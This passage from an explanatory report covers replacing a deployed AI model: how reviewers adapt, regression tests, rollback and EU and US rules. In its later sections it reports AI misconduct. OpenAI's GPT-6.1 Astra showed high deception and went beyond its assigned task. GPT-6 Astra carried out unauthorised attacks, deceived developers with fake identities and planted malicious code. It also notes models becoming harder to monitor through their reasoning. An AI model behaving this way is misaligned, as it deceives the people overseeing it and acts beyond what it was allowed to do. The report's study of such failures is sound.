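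## Human reviewers who learned the old model's mistakes

Updating a model can make its reviewers' experience out of date. The welfare office's caseworkers know the assistant from months of reading the old model's answers. A new model may send them fewer or different cases, and its mistakes may be unlike those on their checklist. The caseworkers may also trust the new model as much as they trusted the old one, before they have any reason to.

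### A shorter queue

Suppose the office passes a question to a caseworker whenever the assistant answers "I don't know". In the tests by Casey and colleagues, the retiring model gave that answer to 11.7% of the internal questions, and one possible replacement, Qwen3-235B, gave it to 1.06%. If the office gets 10,000 questions a month, a switch like this would cut monthly referrals from 1,170 to 106.

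These figures are rough because the internal set was small. The true number of referrals could be from about 600 to 2,000 before the switch and from almost none to about 580 after it. On the public test, HotpotQA, the same switch would cut referrals only from 550 to 450. The two models Verint actually chose would produce 213 and 319 referrals at their internal rates.

Fewer referrals may also be the right result, since Qwen3-235B was correct more often than the old model. But 1,064 questions a month that used to reach a person would now get an automatic answer. If 5% of those answers were wrong, about 53 residents a month would get bad advice that a caseworker could have prevented. The share could be higher, since models seem to flag many questions they would otherwise get wrong. When Verint's team used a program to tune the prompt for another model, that model made fewer mistakes on the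 internal questions because it flagged more of them.

The caseworkers also read one in fifty of the unflagged conversations, which would find about one of the 53 wrong answers. They could find more by using the time the switch saves. Before the switch, they read 1,170 referrals and about 177 sampled conversations. If a sampled conversation takes as long to read as a referral, they could now read one in eight unflagged conversations and would see six or seven of the 53 wrong answers. An office that moved caseworkers to other work because the queue was shorter would lose the chance to find these extra errors.

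### Breast screening after a software upgrade

An update can also make the reviewers' queue longer. One AI system for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) had a recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, that rose about threefold after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, 2023). The upgrade apparently changed the images the AI received, though the AI itself stayed the same.

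The AI therefore needed a separate threshold for each version of the equipment's software. With these thresholds, it would have recalled 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found (91.4%). It would also have recalled 47 of 138 interval cancers (34.1%), which are diagnosed between screenings.

A threefold rise in recalls is hard to overlook, but a clinic could easily have taken a large fall for an improvement.

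Differences in equipment software are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that software versions and image settings on 498 UK machines varied between sites and over time, but it didn't measure the effect on any AI system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which 12 National Health Service sites ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 live cases without acting on its results. The live data had shifted enough that the AI needed a new threshold. Neither example involved a new AI model. The welfare office might see a similar effect if it replaced the search tool that finds documents for the assistant.

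### The same number of cases, but different ones

The AI itself did change in a study by Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. They ran 117,709 past examinations from Norway's screening programme through two versions of Transpara, a commercial system that scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. The newer version was better overall, but some cancers lost the top score:

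| Cancers | Top score, old version | Top score, new version | Gained the top score | Lost it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The new version gave the top score to only one fewer interval cancer than the old version did, but it gave a lower score to 24 (27%) of those the old version had scored highest. In 20 of these 24 cases, both radiologists had originally read the mammogram as normal, so the old version's score would have been the only warning. That warning was weak, though, because only about 6% of examinations with a top score had a cancer.

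The improvement was also uneven. Among invasive cancers found at screening, the new version gave the top score to 21 more of grade 1, whose cells look the least abnormal, and 11 more of grade 2. For grade 3, whose cells look the most abnormal, it gave the top score to nine cancers that the old version had scored lower, but gave a lower score to six that had previously received the top score. The net gain was smaller for grade 3 partly because the old version had already given the top score to 124 of the 139 cancers. But a radiologist who heard only that the new version was better would not know that it scored some grade 3 cancers lower than before.

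Larsen and colleagues worked from past records, so they couldn't measure whether radiologists would have kept relying on the AI for cases it no longer caught.

### Mistakes that aren't on the checklist

Suppose the new model no longer mixes up the two housing schemes, the mistake the caseworkers have learned to watch for, but leaves exceptions out of otherwise sound answers. The caseworkers would then closely check answers about the two schemes, which are now mostly right, and skim the answers with missing exceptions.

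Reviewers can easily overlook an exception missing from an answer. Before Casey and colleagues settled on a way to grade answers, three developers at Verint each marked a set of them separately. In one question, a woman with a pensioner husband asked whether the UK's benefit cap applied to her. According to the source text, the cap may apply to a couple if one of them is under State Pension age. The model's answer was that it didn't apply, and one developer misread the source and marked that answer correct.

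The developers also disagreed about an answer that named only some of the benefits open to a person who had taken voluntary redundancy. They first tried failing an answer only if the omission would cause the user a problem, but this left too many doubtful cases. They settled on a simpler rule that an answer to a request for a list is wrong if it leaves anything out. This rule describes a right answer, so it should work better after a change of model than a list of the old model's habits. The office could rewrite its checklist in the same way, for example by asking whether the answer mentions every exception in the city's rules.

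Some reviewers also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, if the provider shows it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more capable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. A reviewer who found the old model's mistakes by reading its reasoning may therefore get fewer clues from a newer model.

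### Learning when to trust an AI partner

People who work with an AI form a mental model of where it is reliable. A caseworker who skims the assistant's answers about opening hours, for example, is trusting it on that subject. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran the standard experiment on how an update affects people's mental models. They describe it in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a short companion to their paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams*.

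They give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may keep relying on the AI for these patients even though it has become less accurate for them.

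In the experiment, online workers played a game with an AI called Marvin, which recommended whether to label each object as defective. The true labels were random, so players couldn't get better at the task itself and could only learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares. In each of 150 rounds, a player could either accept Marvin's recommendation or have the game compute the correct answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while having the game compute the answer earned nothing.

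Marvin started with an accuracy of 80%. A player who accepted everything would break even on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. A player who knew exactly when to accept would earn 3.2 cents a round. After 75 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of players, the update only removed mistakes. For example, Marvin might still fail on small blue squares but now get the larger ones right. For another group, the update also introduced mistakes on objects that Marvin used to get right.

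Players earned more after an update that only removed mistakes. When an update introduced new mistakes, they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80% accuracy, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

The payoffs help to explain this. In the worst case, all the new version's mistakes would fall on objects that the player had learned to accept. Someone who kept to the old rule would then accept correctly on 65% of objects and wrongly on 15%, and earn

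$$0.65 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 0.2 \text{ cents a round}$$

Accepting everything would earn 1 cent a round, so the player would be better off forgetting what the old version had taught them.

Players in the game eventually adjusted, but they saw the result of every choice immediately. A caseworker who approves a wrong answer may never hear about it, or may hear only months later, when the resident appeals. Caseworkers would probably take much longer to adjust, and some might never adjust.

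### The compatibility score

To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

The score equals 1 minus the negative flip rate as Sheng and Lu calculate it, so an update that brings no new mistakes scores 1. The earlier example of 1,000 residents' questions, with 27 new mistakes and a flip rate of 3%, scores 0.97.

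That looks high, but what it means for the caseworkers depends on which 27 questions the new model gets wrong. They will probably catch most of the mistakes if all of them concern the two housing schemes, because they already read those answers carefully, but they will miss most of them if all concern opening hours. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define an update as compatible with a particular person's mental model if it stays right on every case where that person trusts the AI and the old version was right. A deployer could estimate this by counting new mistakes separately for the topics its reviewers skim.

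Ordinary training doesn't produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a patient would die in hospital and whether a borrower would fail to repay. They trained an old version of each on 200 examples and a new version on 5,000. All six new versions were better, but their compatibility scores, which measure the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score belonged to a model of hospital deaths whose AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic change, so an ordinary update may lose fewer of the old version's correct predictions.

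The developer can trade some accuracy for compatibility. Training normally minimises a loss L, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Bansal and colleagues minimised

$$L_c = L + \lambda D$$

where D charges the same loss again on the cases that the old version got right, and λ sets the size of this extra charge. Increasing λ at first made the new version more compatible at little cost in accuracy, but pushing compatibility further cost more. They also tried making the new version imitate the old one's predictions. This worked less well, because it also copied the old version's badly calibrated confidence.

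*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the update to each user. This improved the trade-off, though the size of the improvement varied widely between users. But a provider with thousands of customers is unlikely to fit an update to one office's caseworkers.

The office could instead retrain the caseworkers. Bansal and colleagues doubt this is always practical, because updates may come too often or change too much to relearn, and developers often can't summarise the changes in terms people can use. Showing reviewers the model's confidence in each answer might help them decide when to trust it, but only if the model is right more often when it is more confident.

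### Whether reviewers notice a new model

Reviewers who noticed a change in the model might start checking more carefully. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) tested whether people notice such changes in *What Lies Beneath?* They asked 252 participants to identify the people in Civil War portraits with the help of a face-recognition search. Each participant did eight rounds, and the search used either an older or a newer model, chosen at random each round. After every round but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous round.

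They were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of the comparisons where the model had changed, but also in 62% of those where it hadn't.

The old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20. Participants could see the number of results for both rounds when they made their judgement, but they paid more attention to how accurate the results seemed. On average they rated the new model as more accurate, so they had some sense of its quality even though they couldn't tell when it was running.

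Most rounds used a different photograph, which made the comparison harder, and caseworkers have months of experience with the old model rather than a few minutes. Still, the office shouldn't count on them to notice a swap. The law may require the office to keep a person in charge, but that person can't adjust for a change nobody has told them about.

Other research suggests that trust tends to persist. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) similarly argues that someone who has seen an AI do well at one task may expect it to do as well at a very different one.

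Telling people about an update seems to affect their trust, but not always in the way the office needs. *Assessing Policy Updates* also describes a finding by Pareek and colleagues that even a bare notice of an update can help repair trust after a failure, but the caseworkers should probably trust a new model less until someone has tested it. A useful notice would therefore include the date of the change, a request to read answers they would normally skim, and any topics where the new model is known to do worse.

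All this evidence comes from games, face recognition, medical images and other systems unlike a chatbot. There seems to be no published experiment in which people learned one language model's mistakes by reviewing its answers and then reviewed another model's. Such an experiment could mix known wrong answers into the reviewers' queue before and after the swap, tell only half of the reviewers about the change, and compare how many wrong answers each group caught. Until someone runs it, we can only guess how large the effect is on reviewers like the caseworkers.

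## Testing a model change before adopting it

Caseworkers may not notice that the assistant's model has changed, so the welfare office has to test a new model before residents see its answers. Suppose the hosting company announces that it will withdraw the current model in 60 days and recommends a successor. The office has been using an alias, which the company could move to the successor before the office has tested anything. The office's first step is therefore to switch to the name of the current snapshot.

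Most published procedures for the next steps are proposals that nobody has tested at scale. Verint and Tursio both report that they ran the new models on a fixed set of questions before switching. Many deployers may do much less, since few of the commit messages Kim studied mention any evaluation.

### Listing what depends on the model

The office can't retest a check that it has forgotten about, so it starts with a list:

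| What depends on the model | Test on the new model |
|---|---|
| Rule against deciding entitlement | Ask several hundred entitlement questions, including some that press for a ruling |
| Text filter | Have caseworkers find wrong answers from the new model, then run the filter on them |
| Activation monitor | Rerun the stored harmless prompts and the labelled harmful cases |
| Judge's cut-off of 3 | Have caseworkers grade some new answers and compare |
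| Caseworkers' checklist | Read answers on topics they normally skim |
| The `urgency` field | Count the records that the program can't read |
| Refusal to forge letters | Ask in many ways, with and without an uploaded image |

The last two are easy to leave out because nobody at the office thinks of them as checks. The list can also be longer than it looks. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that one question may pass through several separate model calls. One call might screen the question for safety, another might rewrite it for the search tool, and a third might write the answer. Each call has its own prompt, which needs its own tests.

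These tests make up the regression suite. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends filling it with core tasks and past failures, then freezing it so that results from different versions are comparable. The proposal draws on work with one clinical research platform, and Zhou has not evaluated it across organisations. Under this proposal, the office would rerun the suite after changing the model, the provider, the prompts, the search ranking or much of the document collection. After a change of provider, it would run the full suite and also test the system with deliberate attacks. After a small change of wording, it would run only part of the suite.

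Zhou also suggests planting invented names and record numbers in the test documents and checking whether they appear in answers where they don't belong. The office could test its identity-number filter this way without using any resident's data.

Badagi and colleagues would first check for failures that an earlier prompt change had fixed, because the fix may not work on the new model. They also advise changing one thing at a time. The office would run the new model with the old prompts, and rewrite the prompts only after seeing how the model behaved with them. If it changed both at once and the results got worse, it wouldn't know which change to undo.

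Their rule is to block deployment until the new model matches the old baseline. But a team can keep rewriting its prompts until the test suite passes, as Tursio did. To guard against this, the office could set aside a third of its test cases and run them only once, at the end.

A frozen suite also contains mostly the old model's mistakes, so caseworkers need to read a fresh sample of the new model's answers too.

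### Written requirements and gates

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a way to use test results to decide whether to adopt an update. The deployer first writes down how the model must behave, with a measurable threshold for each requirement. It then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. If any group scores below its threshold, a gate blocks the update until someone has reviewed it.

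Their example is an assistant that writes code for company servers. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all of its JSON output must follow the format rules, and none of its code may fail a security check. A new model that wrote much better database code but sometimes broke the JSON rules would fail the gate, even if its overall score was higher.

Chishti and colleagues tested the idea on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts in three groups (login functions, data validation and structured output), ran each one three to five times, and collected the answers by hand through Claude's website.

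The code for logins and database queries stayed stable across the models, but the structured output varied. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list of items. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when it should have written Python. When a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty, citing security concerns. An empty result might be the better answer, but a program built for the older behaviour would still have received no data.

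One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed something behind the scenes, but chance would explain the failure just as well, because they also found that the same prompt could produce output that passed in one run and failed in another.

The trial shows that a small team can write such requirements and find real differences with them. It is much weaker evidence that grouped tests reveal regressions an overall score would hide, because the paper gives no overall scores to compare. It also gives no failure rates, and 25 prompts in three groups is only about eight per group. A model that fails 30% of the time on a group's tasks still has a 6% chance of passing all eight prompts. Chishti and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by intuition and that how to set them properly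 is an open question.

Badagi and colleagues are mainly worried about silent updates, which providers make without changing the model's name. The gate they propose can't block these updates, because a silent update is already running by the time a deployer can test it. The tests can only warn the deployer afterward, which is why Badagi and colleagues want them run every day as well as before a migration.

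### How many cases a test needs

A threshold of zero failures sounds strict, but how strict it is depends on the number of tests. Suppose the office runs 300 known bad answers through a check and the check catches every one. If the check really missed 1% of bad answers, the chance of this result would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

The office can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, but it can't claim much more. With 50 tests, a check that misses 1% of cases would get a perfect score 61% of the time. Because a zero-failure requirement is easier to pass with fewer tests, it should state the number of tests along with the threshold.

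The 300 tests also have to be different cases. Running 60 cases five times each shows how consistent the system is on those 60, but not how it would handle others.

Comparing two versions takes more cases than testing one. If the miss rate was p₁ on the old version and is p₂ on the new one, the number of cases needed for each version is roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

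The 1.96 gives a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real change of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 cases per version. Larger changes need far fewer:

| Miss rate, old version | Miss rate, new version | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
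| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 40% | 30 |

The bottom row is the earlier example of a judge whose catch rate falls from 90% to 60%. Detecting the Mistral update that halved a monitor's detections would take a similarly small number of cases. So the office can test for the worst silent failures, and only small changes in rare misses are beyond what it can detect.

Each "case" in the table is a bad answer, though, and bad answers are scarce. If the new model gives ten per thousand, caseworkers would have to read about 3,000 of its answers to find 30, and 230,000, nearly two years of traffic, to find 2,300. The office can find them faster by concentrating on difficult questions, but the catch rate it measures will then apply to those questions and may differ for the rest.

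Testing both versions on the same cases can help a good deal. If each version is tested on a separate set, the formula for comparing them has to allow for the chance that one set is harder. A shared set removes that problem, and only the cases where the versions disagree help show which one is better.

Take the most favourable situation, in which a new judge misses everything the old one missed and another 1% of bad answers besides. If the two judges were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of six disagreements all going the same way would be

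$$2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 0.03$$

This is below 5%, so six new misses with no improvements to offset them are enough to conclude that the new judge is worse. In a set of about 800 bad answers, the office should expect eight such misses and would see at least six about 80% of the time. It therefore needs 800 cases in total, whereas testing the judges on separate sets would take 2,300 cases for each.

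Pairing saves fewer cases if the two versions miss different ones. If the new judge also catches half of what the old one missed, but offsets those gains with new misses, the office needs about 1,600 cases. If the two rarely miss the same case, pairing saves nothing. Updates usually bring both negative and positive flips, so the office should expect a partial saving. Whatever the saving, pairing also gives the office a list of the specific cases where the new judge did worse, which someone can read.

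For a judge or an activation monitor, testers can run both the old and new versions on exactly the same text. They can't do this when testing how well a filter handles the new model's own answers, because the two models answer differently. Instead, they have to give both models the same questions, compare the results question by question, and count the questions on which a bad answer got through. That count depends on both how often the model gives bad answers and how often the filter misses them, so testers still need to calculate the share of bad answers the filter catches (its catch rate) separately.

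Testing several checks at once also produces more false alarms. If the office runs five independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is a 23% chance that at least one check will seem to have got worse. So a failed gate is a good reason to run more cases before rejecting the model.

### Counting changed outcomes

Some comparisons need no correct answers at all. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a simple measure of how much an update changes what a system does with each request:

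$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here x is a request drawn from the deployment's normal traffic 𝒟, and g is the outcome a version of the system produces for it, such as answering, declining, escalating to a person or authorising an action. D is the share of requests for which versions t and t+1 produce different outcomes. The deployer estimates D on its regression suite.

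Suppose the office runs 1,000 saved questions through both models:

| | New model answers | New model refers to a caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model answers** | 840 | 40 |
| **Old model refers to a caseworker** | 40 | 80 |

Both models refer 120 questions to caseworkers, so the queue would stay the same length. But the outcome changed for 80 questions, so D is 8%. The 40 questions that used to reach a person and now get an automatic answer are the ones to read first.

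Abbas and colleagues stress that a change in outcome is not necessarily a failure, since the new model may be right to answer some of those 40. D also can't detect a change in the content of an answer, so it stays the same if both models answer a resident's question about her lodger's rent but only the new one gets it wrong. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness as well. The paper has no experiment, so nobody yet knows what values of D are typical. Because models vary from run to run, the office should also compare the old model with itself. If 3% of outcomes differ between two runs of the old model, some of an 8% difference between the old and new models may be ordinary variation.

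For setting thresholds, the same paper suggests separating harms that a deployer can reasonably price, such as a mistaken refund, from severe harms that it shouldn't trade against anything else. Each severe harm gets a maximum probability, and the deployer rejects any system that exceeds it, even if that system is cheaper or better in other ways. The limit should hold for every affected group as well as on average. The office might therefore separately test questions from residents who write in another language.

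### Approval and trials on real traffic

Zhou recommends agreeing in advance on which test results block a release, and separating the people who build the system from those who review its tests. Both seem wise when a shutdown date is approaching, since a team that has spent a month on a migration will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Badagi and colleagues add that a deployer should be able to look up which model version and prompt produced any answer, along with the latest test results for that prompt. Without such records, the office couldn't tell a resident which model had advised her.

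After approval, the office tries the new model on copied traffic, often called a shadow deployment. The old model keeps answering residents while the new one receives copies of their questions, and the office stores the new model's answers without sending them. This tests the model on what people really ask, at no risk to them. The 12 National Health Service sites ran Google's mammography AI this way, without acting on its results, and learned that it needed a new threshold. AI developers do something similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on the company's internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

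Copied traffic works less well for long conversations, because a resident's second message responds to the old model's answer and may make no sense as a reply to the new model's. The office can compare first answers fairly, but it has to let some residents use the new model to see how they react to it.

Zhou suggests testing the new model in a limited release, with stopping criteria fixed beforehand. If the office gave the model to 5% of residents, the trial would cover about 500 conversations a month. Suppose bad answers reached residents in 1% of conversations before the change. Even if the office knew this rate exactly, detecting a rise to 2% would take about 1,000 conversations, or two months, which is the whole notice period. A limited release of a few weeks can therefore reveal only large failures. The office should also be careful about what it measures, since OpenAI's sycophantic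 GPT-4o update did well in a small user trial partly because people liked its replies.

### When rollback stops working

If the trial goes badly, the office can roll back to the old version, but it also has to restore everything that went with that version. For example, if it had lowered the monitor's threshold to suit the new model and then brought back the old model without resetting it, the threshold would again be wrong for the model in use.

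Rollback also requires that the old model still exists. A deployer that uses a closed model can send it requests but has no copy of it. After the shutdown date, those requests return an error or go to a successor, which may be the model the deployer wants to stop using. The office's 60 days therefore have to cover the tests, the trials and any period of live use in which it can still switch back to the old model. If tests take 30 days and copied traffic another 20, ten days remain for that live use. Most of the migrations in Kim's study came after the shutdown, so those deployers could not roll back.

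Badagi and colleagues say that providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release, but Google deprecated one after eight weeks. When a provider changes the software around a model without renaming the model, the deployer has no old version to select.

A shutdown also weakens the gate, because a deployer that rejects the successor can't stay with the old model after the shutdown date and has to find a third option. The welfare office is better placed than most because its model is openly downloadable. It can save the weights and settings now and have another company run the model later, though it would have to test that service as well. A deployer of a closed model could keep a second vendor's model tested and ready, but that model will eventually be retired too.

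Otherwise the office can switch the assistant off, or limit it to routine questions such as opening hours and send the rest to staff. Handling 10,000 conversations a month at ten minutes each would take about ten full-time caseworkers. It is better to find out before the shutdown whether the office can spare them.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

Providers also check whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further directions.

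These faults are especially worrying in a model that works alone. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in handling tasks without human help. A deployer might have responded to that improvement by having people check less of the model's work.

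OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1 despite the commercial cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came just before the company's annual developer event and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also reports that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI had no release test for the fault that mattered in GPT-4o in 2025, but by September 2026 it had tests for deception and for exceeding a task, and it acted on the results.

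One blocked release doesn't show that the gate is strict enough. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In the institute's simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It also created fake identities to deceive developers and planted malicious code in open-source projects. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

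OpenAI could wait without interrupting service to customers because GPT-6 Astra was still running. It said it would build later versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults. Seven weeks later it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it did release. The card has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI evidently tested the new model for at least one kind of deception.

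A provider's gate covers only the behaviour that the provider tests. The welfare office could not have learned from OpenAI's gate whether GPT-6.2 Astra still writes "[refer]" in the form the office's software expects. A gate also depends on the provider's willingness to lose money. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should make it, because competitors have a strong incentive to release their own models during the delay. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

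## What laws and safety policies require after a model change

Few governments approve models before release, although Jackson would like them to. Several have rules or guidance on what should happen when a model changes, and the largest AI developers have their own policies.

Suppose a software vendor supplies a bank with a tool that assesses loan applications and a hospital with a tool that flags suspicious X-rays. Both tools call the underlying model through an alias. The vendor then points the alias to a new model without telling either customer.

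The rules differ mainly in which changes trigger new checks and who has to do the checking:

| Rule | Change that triggers new checks | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Substantial modification" | The company responsible for the whole system | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | A change that undermines the last safety report | The model's developer | Voluntary |
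| US medical device law | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it | The device maker | In force |
| US guidance on banks' models | No fixed trigger | The bank | Not enforceable, leaves out generative AI |
| US framework for bank examiners | "Material change" | The bank | Not binding on banks |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The model's developer | In force |
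| Developers' own frameworks | Mostly a large gain in capability | The model's developer | Company policy |

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as tools that assess people's creditworthiness. Those duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, which the National Law Review says include credit assessment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. So if the vendor moved the alias in December 2026, the Act's high-risk rules would not yet require anyone to recheck the bank's tool.

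Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The company responsible must then comply in full. If the vendor moved the alias in January 2028, the change could end the exemption, and the vendor would need its tests and documents ready the same day. The vendor therefore has a strong reason to decide that the change wasn't significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they have changed.

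The 2030 date could matter to the welfare office because the Act's high-risk list also covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits. The office's assistant may fall outside the list, since its prompt forbids it to judge eligibility. If a new model did so anyway, the category wouldn't necessarily change, because the Act classifies such systems by their intended purpose. Residents could then be told whether they are eligible by a system that nobody had assessed as high-risk.

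### What counts as a substantial modification

Once the high-risk duties apply, a "substantial modification" will be the main trigger for new checks. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's technical requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose can also qualify. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the requirements. For credit tools, the Act lets the vendor do this assessment itself.

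The technical requirements include accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. If a new model made mistakes that the bank's loan officers couldn't spot, the change would probably affect compliance, and the vendor would need a new assessment. But the assessment would happen only if someone noticed that oversight had failed.

The definition covers changes by which compliance "is affected". The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, is wider and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under that wording, nearly every replacement of the underlying model would require a new assessment. If the narrower wording applied, the vendor would first have to test the new model to learn whether it needed one, and a vendor that skipped the tests could claim it knew of no effect. Recitals help courts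 interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the vendor has some room to argue for the narrower wording.

The exemption for planned changes may not help much with aliases. *Recital 128* describes it for systems that keep "learning" after release by automatically adapting how they work, and a model that the vendor swaps by hand isn't learning in this sense. Under Article 43, the original assessment must also have specified the exempt changes and the resulting performance.

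The definition in Article 3 is more generous, because it excludes unforeseen effects on compliance if, and only if, the assessment had planned for the change. A vendor could therefore try to plan for model swaps in its assessment, and it would have a reasonable case if the plan named the successor and the tests it had to pass. A plan to use whatever model the alias points to would be much weaker, since the vendor can't have assessed a model that didn't exist yet.

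The European Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank. CERRE also notes that adapting a system to a new use can make it high-risk.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, the "provider" of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under their own name. The provider is often not the company that trained the model. In the example, the vendor is the provider of the lending tool and the bank is its deployer. If the bank had built the tool itself on another company's model, the bank would be the provider and would have to decide whether each move of the alias required a new assessment.

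A deployer can also become the provider later, by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Suppose the bank's staff switch the lending tool to another model from its menu. If this is a substantial modification, the bank takes over the provider's duties, including the new assessment. The Omnibus requires the original vendor to help by sharing technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it had said clearly that its ordinary system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

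When the vendor points the alias to a different model, the bank remains a deployer. It is less clear who the provider is if the vendor itself relies on an alias and the company that trained the model changes where it points. Under Article 25, any "third party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Taken literally, this could make the model company the provider of a lending tool it has never seen. Lawmakers probably didn't intend that, and the vendor seems more likely to stay responsible, although it can reassess only the changes it knows about.

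The Act addresses this by requiring the vendor and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The European Union has made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. A sensible agreement would require notice of model changes, though the Act doesn't specifically mention notice. The bank, as a deployer, isn't a party to the agreement.

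The bank does have its own duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, resist relying on them automatically, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Neither article explicitly requires retraining these people when the model changes. But the duty lasts as long as the bank uses the system, so training based on the old model's mistakes would presumably become inadequate once the new model made different ones.

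The provider's instructions must describe any changes planned in advance, so the bank should at least know that a planned swap is possible. An unplanned swap that affects compliance should lead to a new assessment and new instructions. But if the provider wrongly decides that the swap isn't substantial, the bank may hear nothing and keep following instructions for the old model.

Before first using a credit-scoring system, the bank must also assess the system's possible effects on people's fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee it. The bank must update this assessment when it considers that something in the assessment has changed, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the change.

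### Medical devices with a plan for changes

US law is clearer about the hospital's tool, if the tool is a medical device. The maker normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a device with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

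The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

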